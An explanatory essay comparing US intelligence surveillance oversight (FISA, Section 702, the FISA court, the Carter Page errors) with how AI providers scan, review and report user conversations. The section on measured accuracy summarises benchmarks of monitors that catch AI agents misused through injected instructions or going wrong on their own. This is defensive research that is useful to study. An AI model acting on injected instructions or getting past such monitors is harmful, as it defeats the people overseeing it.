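# Lessons from intelligence surveillance oversight for monitoring how AI systems are used

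## Two systems of monitoring and why they are compared

Intelligence agencies gather signals intelligence by intercepting or otherwise obtaining electronic communications and data about them. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) does most of this work. AI providers, the companies that run AI models as a service, now do something similar. They scan what people type to their models for signs of misuse (such as planning violence or running a fraud), let staff read some of the conversations, and report some users to the police.

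AI providers mostly write their own rules for monitoring use and check their own compliance. The intelligence agencies once worked in much the same way. Since the late 1970s they have had a secret court, limits on data use, audits and outside overseers, and the government has declassified enough records to show where these safeguards worked and where they failed. AI monitoring is only a few years old and has almost no comparable public record. The record of intelligence oversight is therefore probably the best evidence available, provided the comparison accounts for the differences between the two systems.

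### The Church Committee and FISA

In 1975 the US Senate set up a committee under Senator Frank Church to investigate the intelligence agencies, after press reports that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had spied on Americans at home. The Church Committee found that, under an operation called SHAMROCK, the big telegraph companies had for about thirty years given the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams without a warrant. In another operation, MINARET, the NSA kept a watch list that included more than a thousand Americans, many of them opponents of the Vietnam War or civil rights campaigners, and passed their intercepted messages to other agencies. The committee also documented CIA mail opening and the FBI's surveillance of Martin Luther King Jr.

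The committee's explanation of how this happened shaped the law that followed. Presidents of both parties had claimed a power to order surveillance for national security, nobody outside the executive branch checked how they used it, and lists that began with foreign threats grew to include domestic dissent. The Supreme Court had addressed part of the problem in 1972, when it ruled that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups on security grounds, but it left open the rule for foreign powers and their agents.

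Congress answered that question with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). The act created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISA court), made up of eleven federal judges, chosen by the Chief Justice, who sit in secret and usually hear only the government. Under the original part of the act, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that the target uses, or is about to use, the phone line or account in question. This is fairly close to an ordinary warrant, with a judge ruling on each target.

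### Section 702, the phone-records program and Executive Order 12333

Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, does not require a court ruling on each target. It lets the government require US companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The court approves the rules for this once a year, and analysts pick the targets under those rules. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the court issued 278 individual orders in 2025, covering an estimated 606 targets. Under Section 702 it issued three orders, one of them a refusal, and the agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets, a fifth more than the year before.

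The phone-records program had no targets at the collection stage. From 2006 the FISA court ordered phone companies to give the NSA, every day, records of nearly all their customers' calls. The records showed which number called which, when, and for how long, but not what anyone said. The legal basis was Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allowed the government to obtain records relevant to an investigation. The government argued that all the records were relevant because some of them might be, and the court accepted this in secret. Analysts needed a reason to suspect a particular number before they searched the database. The public learned of the program in 2013 from documents that the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked, and a 2015 law ended it.

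Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, involves no court. It governs most of what the NSA collects outside the United States, under procedures that the Attorney General approves. The rules can therefore depend as much on where the NSA collects a message as on whose message it is. Section 702 and its court apply when a US email company hands over a foreigner's email, but generally not when the NSA takes the same email off a cable abroad. A 2022 order added privacy rules that cover people of any nationality, and a way for people in qualifying countries to file complaints.

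### One email through the Section 702 system

Suppose a missile-parts broker in another country uses an account with a US email company to write to an engineer in Ohio.

The first safeguard applies before anyone has chosen the broker as a target. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the FISA court a certification, which describes the kind of intelligence they want (here, on the spread of weapons of mass destruction), along with rules for choosing targets, handling data and searching it. The court checks whether the certification and rules comply with the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. It sometimes refuses approval. In February 2025, according to ODNI, it rejected a new certification on drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not spell out a stricter test for information about US persons, meaning citizens, permanent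 residents and US organizations. The government rewrote the rules, and the court approved them in April.

An NSA analyst, not a judge, decides whether to target the broker. The analyst has to write down facts showing that the person behind the email address is a foreigner, is probably outside the United States, and is likely to have or send intelligence of the approved kind. Justice Department lawyers review every NSA targeting decision afterwards. Once the broker is targeted, the government can direct the email company to hand over the broker's messages.

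The government collects the email to Ohio and any reply along with the target's other messages. The engineer is not a target, and nobody has obtained a warrant for the engineer's side of the exchange. Collecting the communications of people who were merely in contact with a target is called incidental collection. ODNI's figure of 349,823 counts only the targets, not the people who wrote to them.

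Minimization rules then govern how long agencies keep data, who receives it, and whether reports name people. The FBI gets data only on targets relevant to one of its own open, full national security investigations, which in 2025 meant about 3% of all Section 702 targets. If an NSA analyst writes a report about the broker, the engineer normally appears in it only as "a U.S. person". An official who reads the report can ask for the name but must show a need to know it. The NSA revealed 24,487 identities in response to such requests in 2025, nearly twice the previous year's total. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report on foreign hackers' attempts against critical US infrastructure, so the total is not a reliable measure of how often officials ask for names.

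The email is now in a database, and some months later an FBI agent may want to search for the engineer by name, which is called a query. The agent must have specific grounds to think the query will turn up foreign intelligence, write a justification, and get a supervisor or lawyer to approve it. The main dispute over the law is whether the approval should have to come from a judge instead.

The Justice Department then has to audit every FBI query about a US person within 180 days, and the government reports each violation it identifies to the FISA court and Congress. The court can order the agencies to delete data, or narrow or end their authority to collect it. The last check is oversight from outside the agencies by the court, the intelligence committees of Congress, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small federal body that reviews counterterrorism programs.

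Most of this account comes from the intelligence director's office, so it describes how the people who run the system say it should work. In practice, it has sometimes worked less well. A coalition letter posted by Free Press, an advocacy group, cites a 2023 Oversight Board report disclosing that the FBI had searched Section 702 data for the communications of 141 racial justice protesters. This is close to what the Church Committee found, and it happened even though the court, the rules and the audits were all in place. By then, however, the Oversight Board had the job of finding such searches and reporting them publicly.

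### The lapse of June 2026

Congress has always given Section 702 an expiry date. The last major renewal, in April 2024, was for two years, and a later law moved the deadline to 12 June 2026. On 11 June the House failed to pass an extension. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) noted that the resulting lapse was the first since the law passed in 2008. Privacy was only part of the reason. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported that Democrats had opposed an extension since President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a federal housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies.

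Collection continued because the FISA court had approved a one-year certification in March 2026, and under the statute, orders already in force run until they expire. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the end date as 17 March 2027. Companies seem unlikely to refuse to cooperate now, though some commentators suggested they might. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), companies keep their legal immunity for complying, and the court can still hold them in contempt if they do not. The FISA court ruled in 2008 that it could still enforce directives issued under an earlier surveillance law that had expired.

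If Congress does nothing before March, the government will generally need an individual order for each target. Many current targets would not qualify, because Section 702 never required them to be agents of a foreign power. According to the Congressional Research Service, two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, wrote to the Secretary of State six days before the lapse to ask for a plan that included, if necessary, a draft executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. That would return some of the surveillance to presidential authority, which covered all of it before 1978. The lapse was also broader than most of the debate about it. It repealed all of FISA's Title VII, including the sections that require a court order to target a US person who is abroad.

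Supporters of renewal, including senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, want to act before the new Congress, with its Democratic majorities, takes office in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Representative Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House committee, has argued that a renewal passed next year would be a very different law. Supporters plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The government argues that it depends on Section 702 material, which it says contributes to over 60% of the president's daily briefing (Michigan Public, 2026). Opponents want an open debate and a warrant requirement first. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter from 27 groups on 12 November calling for both. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided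 whether to include the renewal in the defense bill, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December, still treated the question as open.

### AI conversations

A chatbot's model usually runs on the provider's computers, so users' messages must reach those computers in a form the model can process. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer sends the provider nothing. Providers often keep conversations for a time, because users want to find them again, engineers need them to fix faults, and some companies train later models on them. Providers monitor conversations partly to keep their models from helping with fraud, hacking or weapons, and partly for legal reasons. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they discover, and a company whose product is used to plan a murder can expect lawsuits.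 Software checks conversations first and flags some for further review.

In both signals intelligence and the monitoring of AI use, an organization holds data on a great many people in order to find a few, and most of that data concerns people who have done nothing wrong. Both also collect information about third parties. Users of AI systems may paste in a friend's messages or describe a colleague's illness, for example, though the friend and the colleague never agreed to have their information collected.

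Both systems also keep some of their rules secret. The FISA court's March 2026 order, which governs all current Section 702 collection, remains unpublished. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to release it by mid-May. The administration refused, according to a letter to colleagues from Ron Wyden, the Oregon senator who has led the push for a warrant requirement (Wyden, 2026). Wyden could describe the court's findings only in a separate classified letter, which senators had to read in a secure room. AI providers publish their usage policies, but they seldom publish the score at which a conversation gets flagged or the instructions their reviewers follow. The justification in both cases is that people who know exactly what triggers attention can avoid it. This is reasonable up to a point, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging how careful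 the rules are.

The people doing the monitoring also know far more than the people overseeing them. The FISA court learns of violations mainly from the government, which can report only those it has identified. An AI provider's regulators and users typically start with even less information, since no court receives such reports from a provider.

The differences are at least as important. The NSA is outside the exchange between the broker and the engineer, whereas an AI provider is a party to the conversation, because the user wrote to the provider's own model and expected an answer from it. The user also has a contract with the provider, with terms that mention monitoring, though users may not read them, and can switch to another provider. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government but generally not private companies. A provider's own penalties are also milder, since it can refuse a request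 or close an account but cannot jail anyone.

Under Section 702, an analyst must name a target and give reasons before collection begins, whereas a provider that scans all its traffic starts with everyone's conversations and searches them to find suspects. In that respect, the provider's monitoring is closer to the phone-records program, but it goes further because the program never collected the content of calls.

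The milder penalties also apply only while the data stays with the company. A provider can choose to report a user to the police, and a government can compel it to hand over conversations. In 2024 Congress widened Section 702's definition of covered companies to include, with a few exceptions, any service provider with access to equipment used to transmit or store electronic communications. Read literally, that definition seems to cover AI providers, in which case a foreigner's chatbot history could enter the same system as the broker's email.

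## How AI providers detect misuse, and how often they are wrong

AI providers mostly look for misuse in stages. Software checks conversations, people review the ones it flags, and a smaller group investigates the cases that seem serious.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company detects misuse of ChatGPT, focusing mostly on violence. As with the intelligence director's account of Section 702, the people who run the system wrote the description, so it describes how the process is meant to work.

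### From the scan to the ban

OpenAI scans what users type and upload, and also monitors their account activity. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), classifiers check text, images and audio in real time. A classifier is a model that scores a conversation for signs of a given kind of misuse. If the score passes a threshold set by the provider, the system flags the conversation. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also sends reviewers more harmless conversations.

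AI providers also use hash matching and blocklists alongside classifiers. Hash matching reduces a file to a short digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of images already identified as illegal. It is fairly reliable but cannot recognize a new image, so OpenAI also uses a classifier from Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-safety software. Blocklists contain known bad items, such as web addresses. OpenAI gets some of its blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to get child abuse images removed from the internet.

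OpenAI also uses reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in steps before they answer. They can consider context that a simpler classifier would miss, such as a user having spent three weeks writing a crime novel. They also cost more to run, which is probably one reason to combine them with cheaper tools. In a small test from *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), checking a thousand queries cost about 2 cents with a small language model and 22 cents with a larger one.

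Some warning signs appear only over time. Suppose a user asks about a school's opening hours on Monday, complains about a former teacher on Wednesday, and asks about the range of a rifle on Friday. Each message is ordinary, and a system that judged them one at a time would probably pass them all. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns within long conversations and across separate ones. Anthropic gives a similar reason for monitoring businesses. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) argues that espionage and data-extortion campaigns become visible only when the company's classifiers can look at many requests together.

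To connect Monday's message with Friday's, the provider has to store both and link them to one account. The provider is then assessing a person from a stored record, which is closer to what an intelligence agency does than to filtering each message and then discarding it.

After the system flags a conversation or an account, a trained reviewer looks at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it, and any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behavior. OpenAI uses people for this step because automated tools can detect a worrying signal without understanding what the user meant. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules, or escalate the case for closer review.

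When OpenAI bans a user, it disables the account, bans their other accounts, and tries to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. If a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates it in more detail, using structured criteria to assess the overall risk and consulting mental health and behavioral experts on difficult cases. A few of these investigations end with a report to the police. OpenAI says it made more than 200 such reports in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

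For some kinds of misuse, the software seems to impose the first penalty without waiting for a human reviewer. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that when someone tries to use ChatGPT to find child sexual abuse material, it will show a warning, remove the conversation and suspend access for 24 hours. If the person keeps trying, OpenAI may suspend access for longer, close the account or report them to the authorities.

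### Who writes the rules, and who can read a chat

OpenAI writes the rules that its classifiers enforce, and it can change them when it likes. The current version of its *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026 and replaced one from October 2025. Anthropic does the same. The consultancy Forrester complains in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, its advice to business customers, that Anthropic alone sets the scope and sensitivity of its safeguards, "without any real public governance structure".

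A published policy also has to be interpreted. It may ban "threats", but somebody has to decide whether a furious message about an ex-husband is one. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a paper on correcting classifiers' mistakes, points out that there is no agreed formal definition of safety for language models, so in practice the classifier's flags define it. That claim is a little too strong where human reviewers can overrule a flag. But reviewers work on what reaches them, so if a classifier wrongly passes over a conversation, probably nobody will correct the mistake.

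The FISA court approves the NSA's targeting rules, and the Justice Department reviews each targeting decision. None of the providers' accounts describes an equivalent of either check.

The companies are fairly open that people may read chats. OpenAI allows a limited number of authorized staff, and outside service providers under confidentiality obligations, to access content from its consumer services. They may do so to investigate abuse or a security incident, help a user or fix a fault, handle legal matters, or improve OpenAI's models. Users can opt out of access for model improvement, but not for abuse investigations. OpenAI also sends selected content to contractors for labeling and safety work.

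Anthropic makes a similar distinction. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* tells consumers that the company separates chats from their user IDs before anyone reviews them for model training, and that only a few training staff have access. If a safety classifier flags a chat, Anthropic may still use it to enforce its policies, detect harmful content, improve its safety models or do safety research. For business customers of its strongest models, Anthropic says that no employee can read stored conversations by default, but that a small set of approved reviewers can open one in cases such as an automated flag.

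Google differs mainly in what it shows users. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as of February 2026. All five providers reserved the right to have people read conversations, but only Google said so in the interface, where it told Gemini users not to enter "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". OpenAI gives much the same advice on a help page that most users will never open.

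Even users who know the general policy are unlikely to know when a provider has applied it to them. Users find out if OpenAI bans them, but OpenAI does not mention notifying users whose chats a reviewer has read and cleared. Christakis recommends that providers tell users, where feasible, when their conversations are escalated for review, or at least let them see a log of the kinds of access. Providers could object that a notice would also warn the people they are investigating, but that objection is much weaker once a reviewer has closed the case.

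### The base-rate problem

Suppose a provider has one billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning serious violence. Its detector catches 99% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones, but a detector this accurate would be impressive.

Suppose 1,000 of one billion users are dangerous, and a detector flags 99% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 990 dangerous users and about a million others, so roughly one flag in a thousand would be correct.

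This is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a flagged user is dangerous. Writing D for "dangerous" and F for "flagged":

P(D given F) = P(F given D) × P(D) ÷ [P(F given D) × P(D) + P(F given not D) × P(not D)]

= (0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001

The base rate, P(D), is the share of all users who are dangerous. When it is one in a million, even a tiny error rate among harmless users produces far more false flags than there are dangerous people.

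Human review helps a lot. Say that reviewers pass on 95% of the true flags and only 1% of the false ones:

| Stage | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After the detector | 990 | about 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| After human review | about 940 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 12 |

Whether one in twelve is good enough depends on what happens next. It seems a reasonable basis for a specialist to spend an hour on a case, but a poor one for sending armed police to someone's home. The table also leaves out how much reviewing it took to reach that rate. Reviewers have read the private conversations of a million people who had done nothing wrong. At five minutes each, that is about 83,000 hours, or roughly 40 people reading full-time for a year. The process still missed about 60 of the 1,000.

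The false-alarm rate matters much more here than the detection rate. Raising detection from 99% to 100% would find ten more people. Cutting false alarms from 0.1% to 0.01% would reduce the number of harmless users escalated after review from 10,000 to about 1,000, so nearly half of the escalated cases would be real misuse.

The example's most optimistic assumption is probably that reviewers pass on only 1% of the harmless conversations they see. Those conversations, such as violent fiction, angry venting, or a question about a shooting in the news, already looked dangerous to a good detector. If reviewers passed on 10% of them, fewer than one escalated case in a hundred would be real. The example also assumes that the provider scans each user only once. If it ran the same detector every month and the errors were independent from month to month, it would wrongly flag about 12 million people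 over a year.

Detection is more reliable for more common kinds of misuse. If one user in a thousand were committing fraud, about half of the users the same detector flagged would be guilty, even before any human review. The share of false flags is highest for the rare and terrible cases, which providers also cite most often as the reason for monitoring.

Requiring some grounds for suspicion before looking at a person also raises the base rate. If other evidence had pointed the provider to 100,000 users, 100 of them dangerous, the same detector run only on that group would produce 99 true flags and about 100 false ones. It would also miss the other 900 dangerous users, because nothing had pointed to them. That is a real argument for scanning everyone, but a provider that does so gives up a step that Section 702 relies on heavily, and it needs either very low error rates or a lot of human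 reading to make up for it.

### Measured accuracy

OpenAI's April account gives no error rates for its violence detection. Published error rates come mainly from research tests, with a few from companies that use image detectors.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work for *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as email. In some transcripts, the user was pursuing a harmful goal that became clear only over a series of requests. In others, the harmful instruction came from an outside source, such as an email the agent read. The set also included harmless transcripts and ones where the agent refused. The researchers ran 17 versions of a monitor on the transcripts and compared the results with labels showing where the harm began.

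Monitors that judged what the agent was doing scored 0.95 on the first kind of misuse and 0.99 on the second. The score is the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen harmful transcript as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect monitor would score 1. Monitors that judged only the content of the text scored 0.52 on the second kind, barely better than guessing.

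The monitors did worse on timing. A monitor got credit only if its first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful task. Every monitor did poorly on this measure when the harm built up over several requests. This is probably the more relevant result for a provider that wants to stop a crime and not just close an account afterwards.

A score of 0.95 is also a poor guide to how often a monitor would raise false alarms in a real service. Pramod and colleagues set a limit of 10% on the share of harmless transcripts that a monitor could flag. In the illustrative example, a monitor at that limit would flag 100 million innocent people. The researchers note that misuse is far more common in a benchmark than in the real world, and that benchmark results probably overstate real safety. A language model also wrote the agents' side of the transcripts and simulated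 their tools, so the harmless transcripts may be tidier than real conversations.

*StepShield* (2026) tests monitors on a related problem, agents that go wrong without a user misusing them, and does the base-rate calculation. Its best monitor, a language model acting as a judge, caught 95.4% of the bad runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the good ones. About 8% of the runs were bad, so 60% of the judge's alerts were correct. A monitor that looked for fixed patterns caught 86% of the bad runs but also flagged 78% of the good ones, so 91% of its alerts were false. At a base rate of one in a million, even the better monitor would be right only about once in 59,000 flags.

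Lower false-alarm rates are hard to prove as well as to achieve. In the *Online Shift Detection* test, the monitor raised no false alarms on 150 harmless queries, but with so few queries the true rate could still be as high as 2.5%. Showing with the same confidence that it was below 0.1%, the rate in the illustrative example, would have required almost 4,000 harmless queries without a false alarm.

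The figures from real use look better, though they concern a different task. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports results for a new OpenAI classifier for detecting child sexual abuse images. On user-uploaded images, OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. That would make each flag about twice as likely to be right, but OpenAI hasn't published how often either tool's flags are right. Some outside companies gave more direct figures. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban.

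Abuse images are an easier case than threats of violence, partly because they are probably much more common among uploads to such services than would-be killers are among chatbot users. The image is also itself the offense, so a reviewer can usually confirm it by looking. A reviewer who reads a chat about revenge has to guess what the person will do, and usually never finds out whether the guess was right.

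This also makes it hard for a provider to measure what it misses. It can check its flags, but to find the dangerous users its detector missed, it would have to read a random sample of unflagged conversations. At one in a million, that would mean reading millions of harmless chats to find a handful of misses. The estimate would soon be out of date because the mix of conversations keeps changing, as *Regime-Conditional Verification* emphasizes. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research for governments, concluded that monitoring can catch many harmful uses but that the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world has important gaps. The tests published since then have improved the evidence from laboratories more than the evidence from live services.

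### What providers cannot see

Many companies build products on a provider's model, and some have contracts that restrict monitoring. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of this traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs, and the strictest form of this arrangement is called zero data retention. These customers are then responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's rules.

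Under zero retention, automated systems still check each request as it comes in, and OpenAI keeps images that it suspects show child abuse so that a person can review them. It also reserves the right, after written notice, to withdraw the arrangement for particular customers and models where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Outside these exceptions, OpenAI usually cannot connect one request with another or have a person read them.

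Both companies tried to close this gap in 2026. From June, Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, even for customers who had negotiated zero retention. Many of these customers objected, especially in regulated industries. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise it offered later that year. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud storage, Anthropic's software searches it for patterns, and the flags go to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee needs to read anything.

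OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a similar monitoring system in August. The software looks for patterns across related requests, but OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of a suspected problem. The customer gets the full alert and can decide whether to share the content.

These designs make sense when an outsider has stolen an employee's login, since the customer is a victim and wants to know. They make less sense if the customer's own management is responsible, because the flag would go to the people it was about. In OpenAI's version, the company would also have to decide on a penalty without seeing the evidence.

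Government use can be even harder for providers to monitor. In 2024, Microsoft installed GPT-4, an OpenAI model, for US intelligence agencies on a network with no internet connection. Providers' ordinary monitoring does not receive logs from such a network, so the agency or its overseers must do any checking for misuse. Providers can write limits into the contract, but they have little independent means of finding out whether the agency follows them.

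No provider is in a position to monitor how people use open-weight models. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so users can run the model themselves, modify it and remove its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues reported that modified open-weight image models had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child abuse images. They estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A provider's monitoring of its newest model may therefore help for some time, until open-weight models offer the same abilities without monitoring.

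### Whether monitoring mainly reaches ordinary users

These gaps suggest that large institutions and skilled criminals can limit or avoid monitoring more easily than ordinary users can. A large bank can negotiate over who reads its conversations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a financial-industry group spent months working with Anthropic on questions such as what automated review could see and when a person could look. An intelligence agency can run a model on its own network, and a skilled criminal can download one. Someone who asks ChatGPT about their marriage has none of these protections, or at least doesn't know about them, and accepts the standard terms.

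Providers reply in part that they do catch serious, organized misuse. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* covers a group in Poipet, Cambodia, that used the service for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police calls. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian, Iranian ChatGPT Influence Operations* (2026) describes two covert propaganda operations that OpenAI shut down in October. The Russian one ran a fake research center in Latin America and used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. The people behind all three operations used ordinary accounts.

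Anthropic also argues that business customers need monitoring as much as other users do. It says it has seen substantial evidence of attempted misuse, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, and that some cases involved stolen business logins, which are hard to detect without watching for abnormal behavior. For this reason, it demanded data retention even from companies whose contracts ruled it out, and it lost some goodwill with customers as a result.

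Monitoring does reach some dangerous groups, and those groups have to get the strongest models from a provider. But a list of bans shows only what the provider caught, not how much it missed or how many harmless people its staff read about in the process. The customers who could object also got different terms. Software still scans their chats, but their own employees can review what it flags, while a consumer's flagged chat goes to a stranger at the provider or one of its contractors. Most of the million false flags in the illustrative example would fall on consumers.

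## Approval by a secret court

An AI provider can write a new detection rule and apply it to everyone's conversations the same day, while the NSA has to get the FISA court's approval first. The court has two different jobs, and people who argue about whether it works often confuse them. Sometimes a judge decides whether the government may spy on a particular person. At other times a judge decides whether the rules of a whole program are lawful, without seeing the names of the people it will affect.

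### Judging one target

To wiretap someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes, the government applies to the court, setting out its probable cause to believe that the person is an agent of a foreign power. Goitein (2026) explains in *Review and Reform* that the definition of "agent" is narrower for US persons, who count as agents only if they have some potential involvement in crimes such as espionage, sabotage or terrorism.

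Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, gave the fullest public account of the procedure in two letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee. One of the eleven judges is on duty in Washington each week. The government normally sends a near-final draft of its application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A lawyer on the court's staff checks the draft, phones the Justice Department with questions, and writes the judge an analysis that lists any weaknesses. The judge then indicates a likely decision, such as approving the application, adding conditions, asking for more facts or holding a hearing. The government can revise the application, argue for it as it stands, or drop it.

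If there is a hearing, the Justice Department lawyer who prepared the application attends with a witness from the agency that wants the order. Nobody represents the target. Judges also hear only the government when they approve ordinary criminal wiretaps, but a defendant may be able to challenge the wiretap later in open court. According to *DOJ OIG FISA Report*, the Justice Department inspector general's testimony to the Senate, no FISA order had faced that kind of challenge as of 2019 (Horowitz, 2019).

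### Judging a program

For Section 702, the judge receives the yearly certification, the agencies' rules for targeting and handling data, and sworn statements from the agency heads. In reviewing the certification, the judge mostly checks that the right officials have signed it and attached the right documents.

The court reviews the rules more closely. The targeting rules must be "reasonably designed" to limit collection to people believed to be abroad, and to keep the NSA from knowingly collecting messages between people who are all in the United States. The handling rules must meet the statute's definition of minimization. Both sets of rules must satisfy the Fourth Amendment. The judge has 30 days to rule, though the court can extend this, and must write an opinion. If the rules fall short, the government must fix them within 30 days or stop the collection.

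The court doesn't approve the targets, so the government didn't need a judge's permission to add more. According to Goitein, there were 89,138 targets under this kind of approval in 2013 and 291,824 in 2024. The intelligence director's figure for 2025 was higher again, at nearly four times the 2013 number.

Here too, the targets and the Americans who write to them are absent. The companies that hand over the data can object, but they seldom have. Yahoo refused to comply with orders under a predecessor law in 2007, and the court heard arguments from both sides before ruling for the government in 2008. Walton knew of no other case in which an outside party had contested the substance of a government directive before the court. By July 2013 no company had challenged a directive under Section 702.

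### Is the court a rubber stamp?

Critics have long pointed out that the court approves more than 99% of the applications it rules on. Walton replied that this figure covers only final applications and leaves out drafts that the government rewrote or withdrew after hearing that a judge was likely to refuse. The court began counting changes and found that, between July and September 2013, 24.4% of the matters submitted to it were changed substantively because of its questions or actions, not counting corrected typos.

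Walton also pointed out that judges refuse ordinary criminal wiretaps even less often. From 2008 to 2012 they turned down five of 13,593 applications, or about 0.04%. One would expect a high approval rate wherever professional applicants know the standard and can find out in advance whether they have met it.

The 24.4% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because it counts changes to the information the government provided as well as changes to the powers the court granted. An application that gained a paragraph of supporting facts counts the same as one that lost half its scope. Walton acknowledged that deciding which changes were substantial, and whether the court alone had caused them, could be "a judgment call". The law professor Steve Vladeck told CIO, a technology magazine, that the number was "practically useless" unless people knew what sort of pushback it reflected.

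The letters also contained some support for the critics' view. Texas Public Radio (2013) highlighted that the court's staff sometimes met government lawyers two or three times a week. That could look like the court and the government were working too closely together, but it could also just be how a court asks questions when there is only one party to ask.

Approval rates can't show how carefully the court reviews applications, because a careful court and a lazy one could have the same rate. A better test is what happens when an application or a description is wrong. The declassified record has three good examples. The judges in these cases mostly seem to have read what the government gave them, but this did not help much because the information was wrong.

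### Carter Page

Carter Page was a foreign policy adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The FBI was investigating whether people connected with the campaign were working with Russia, and in August 2016 its lawyers thought it was a "close call" whether there was enough evidence to ask for a FISA order against Page. In September the investigators received reports from Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, about Page's alleged dealings with Russian officials, which led the FBI to seek the order. The court approved surveillance in October and renewed it three times, with a different judge each time.

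Horowitz's office reviewed more than a million documents and interviewed over a hundred witnesses. It found seven significant errors or omissions in the first application and a total of 17 by the last renewal. Two of them show the pattern fairly well:

- In January 2017 the FBI interviewed Steele's main source, whose account raised serious doubts about Steele's reports. The applications relied entirely on those reports for the claim that Page was coordinating with Russia. The investigators didn't tell the Justice Department about the doubts, so all three renewals left them out.
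- Page had been an approved contact of another US agency from 2008 to 2013, and had told it about meetings with Russian intelligence officers. One of those contacts overlapped with facts that the application held against Page. None of the four applications mentioned this relationship.

Horowitz found no evidence that the case agents had intended to mislead anyone, but he also found no satisfactory explanation for the errors. An FBI lawyer altered evidence that the bureau used for a 2017 renewal (The Washington Times, 2019) and later pleaded guilty to doing so. Horowitz declined to guess whether a judge with the full facts would have refused the orders. The Justice Department later told the court that at least the last two applications had lacked probable cause.

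The agents told Horowitz's office that they had expected close scrutiny of these applications. That was unusual, and it makes the case more worrying, because they had every reason to be careful. In December 2019 the court wrote that the FBI's conduct "calls into question whether information contained in other FBI applications is reliable". The ACLU's *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2020) quotes that order in a lawsuit over FISA searches of another person, Xiaoxing Xi, and cites the government's admission in 2000 of errors in about 75 applications.

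The FBI responded to those earlier errors with the Woods procedures, which require an agent to keep a file with a document supporting every fact in an application. Horowitz's office later checked 29 other applications against their files. The FBI couldn't find the files for four of them and didn't know whether three of those files had ever existed, according to KPBS (2020). The other 25 applications all had problems, about 20 each on average. In a memo quoted in emptywheel's *The Scope of DOJ IG's FISA Review* (2020), the inspector general did not judge whether any of these problems mattered.

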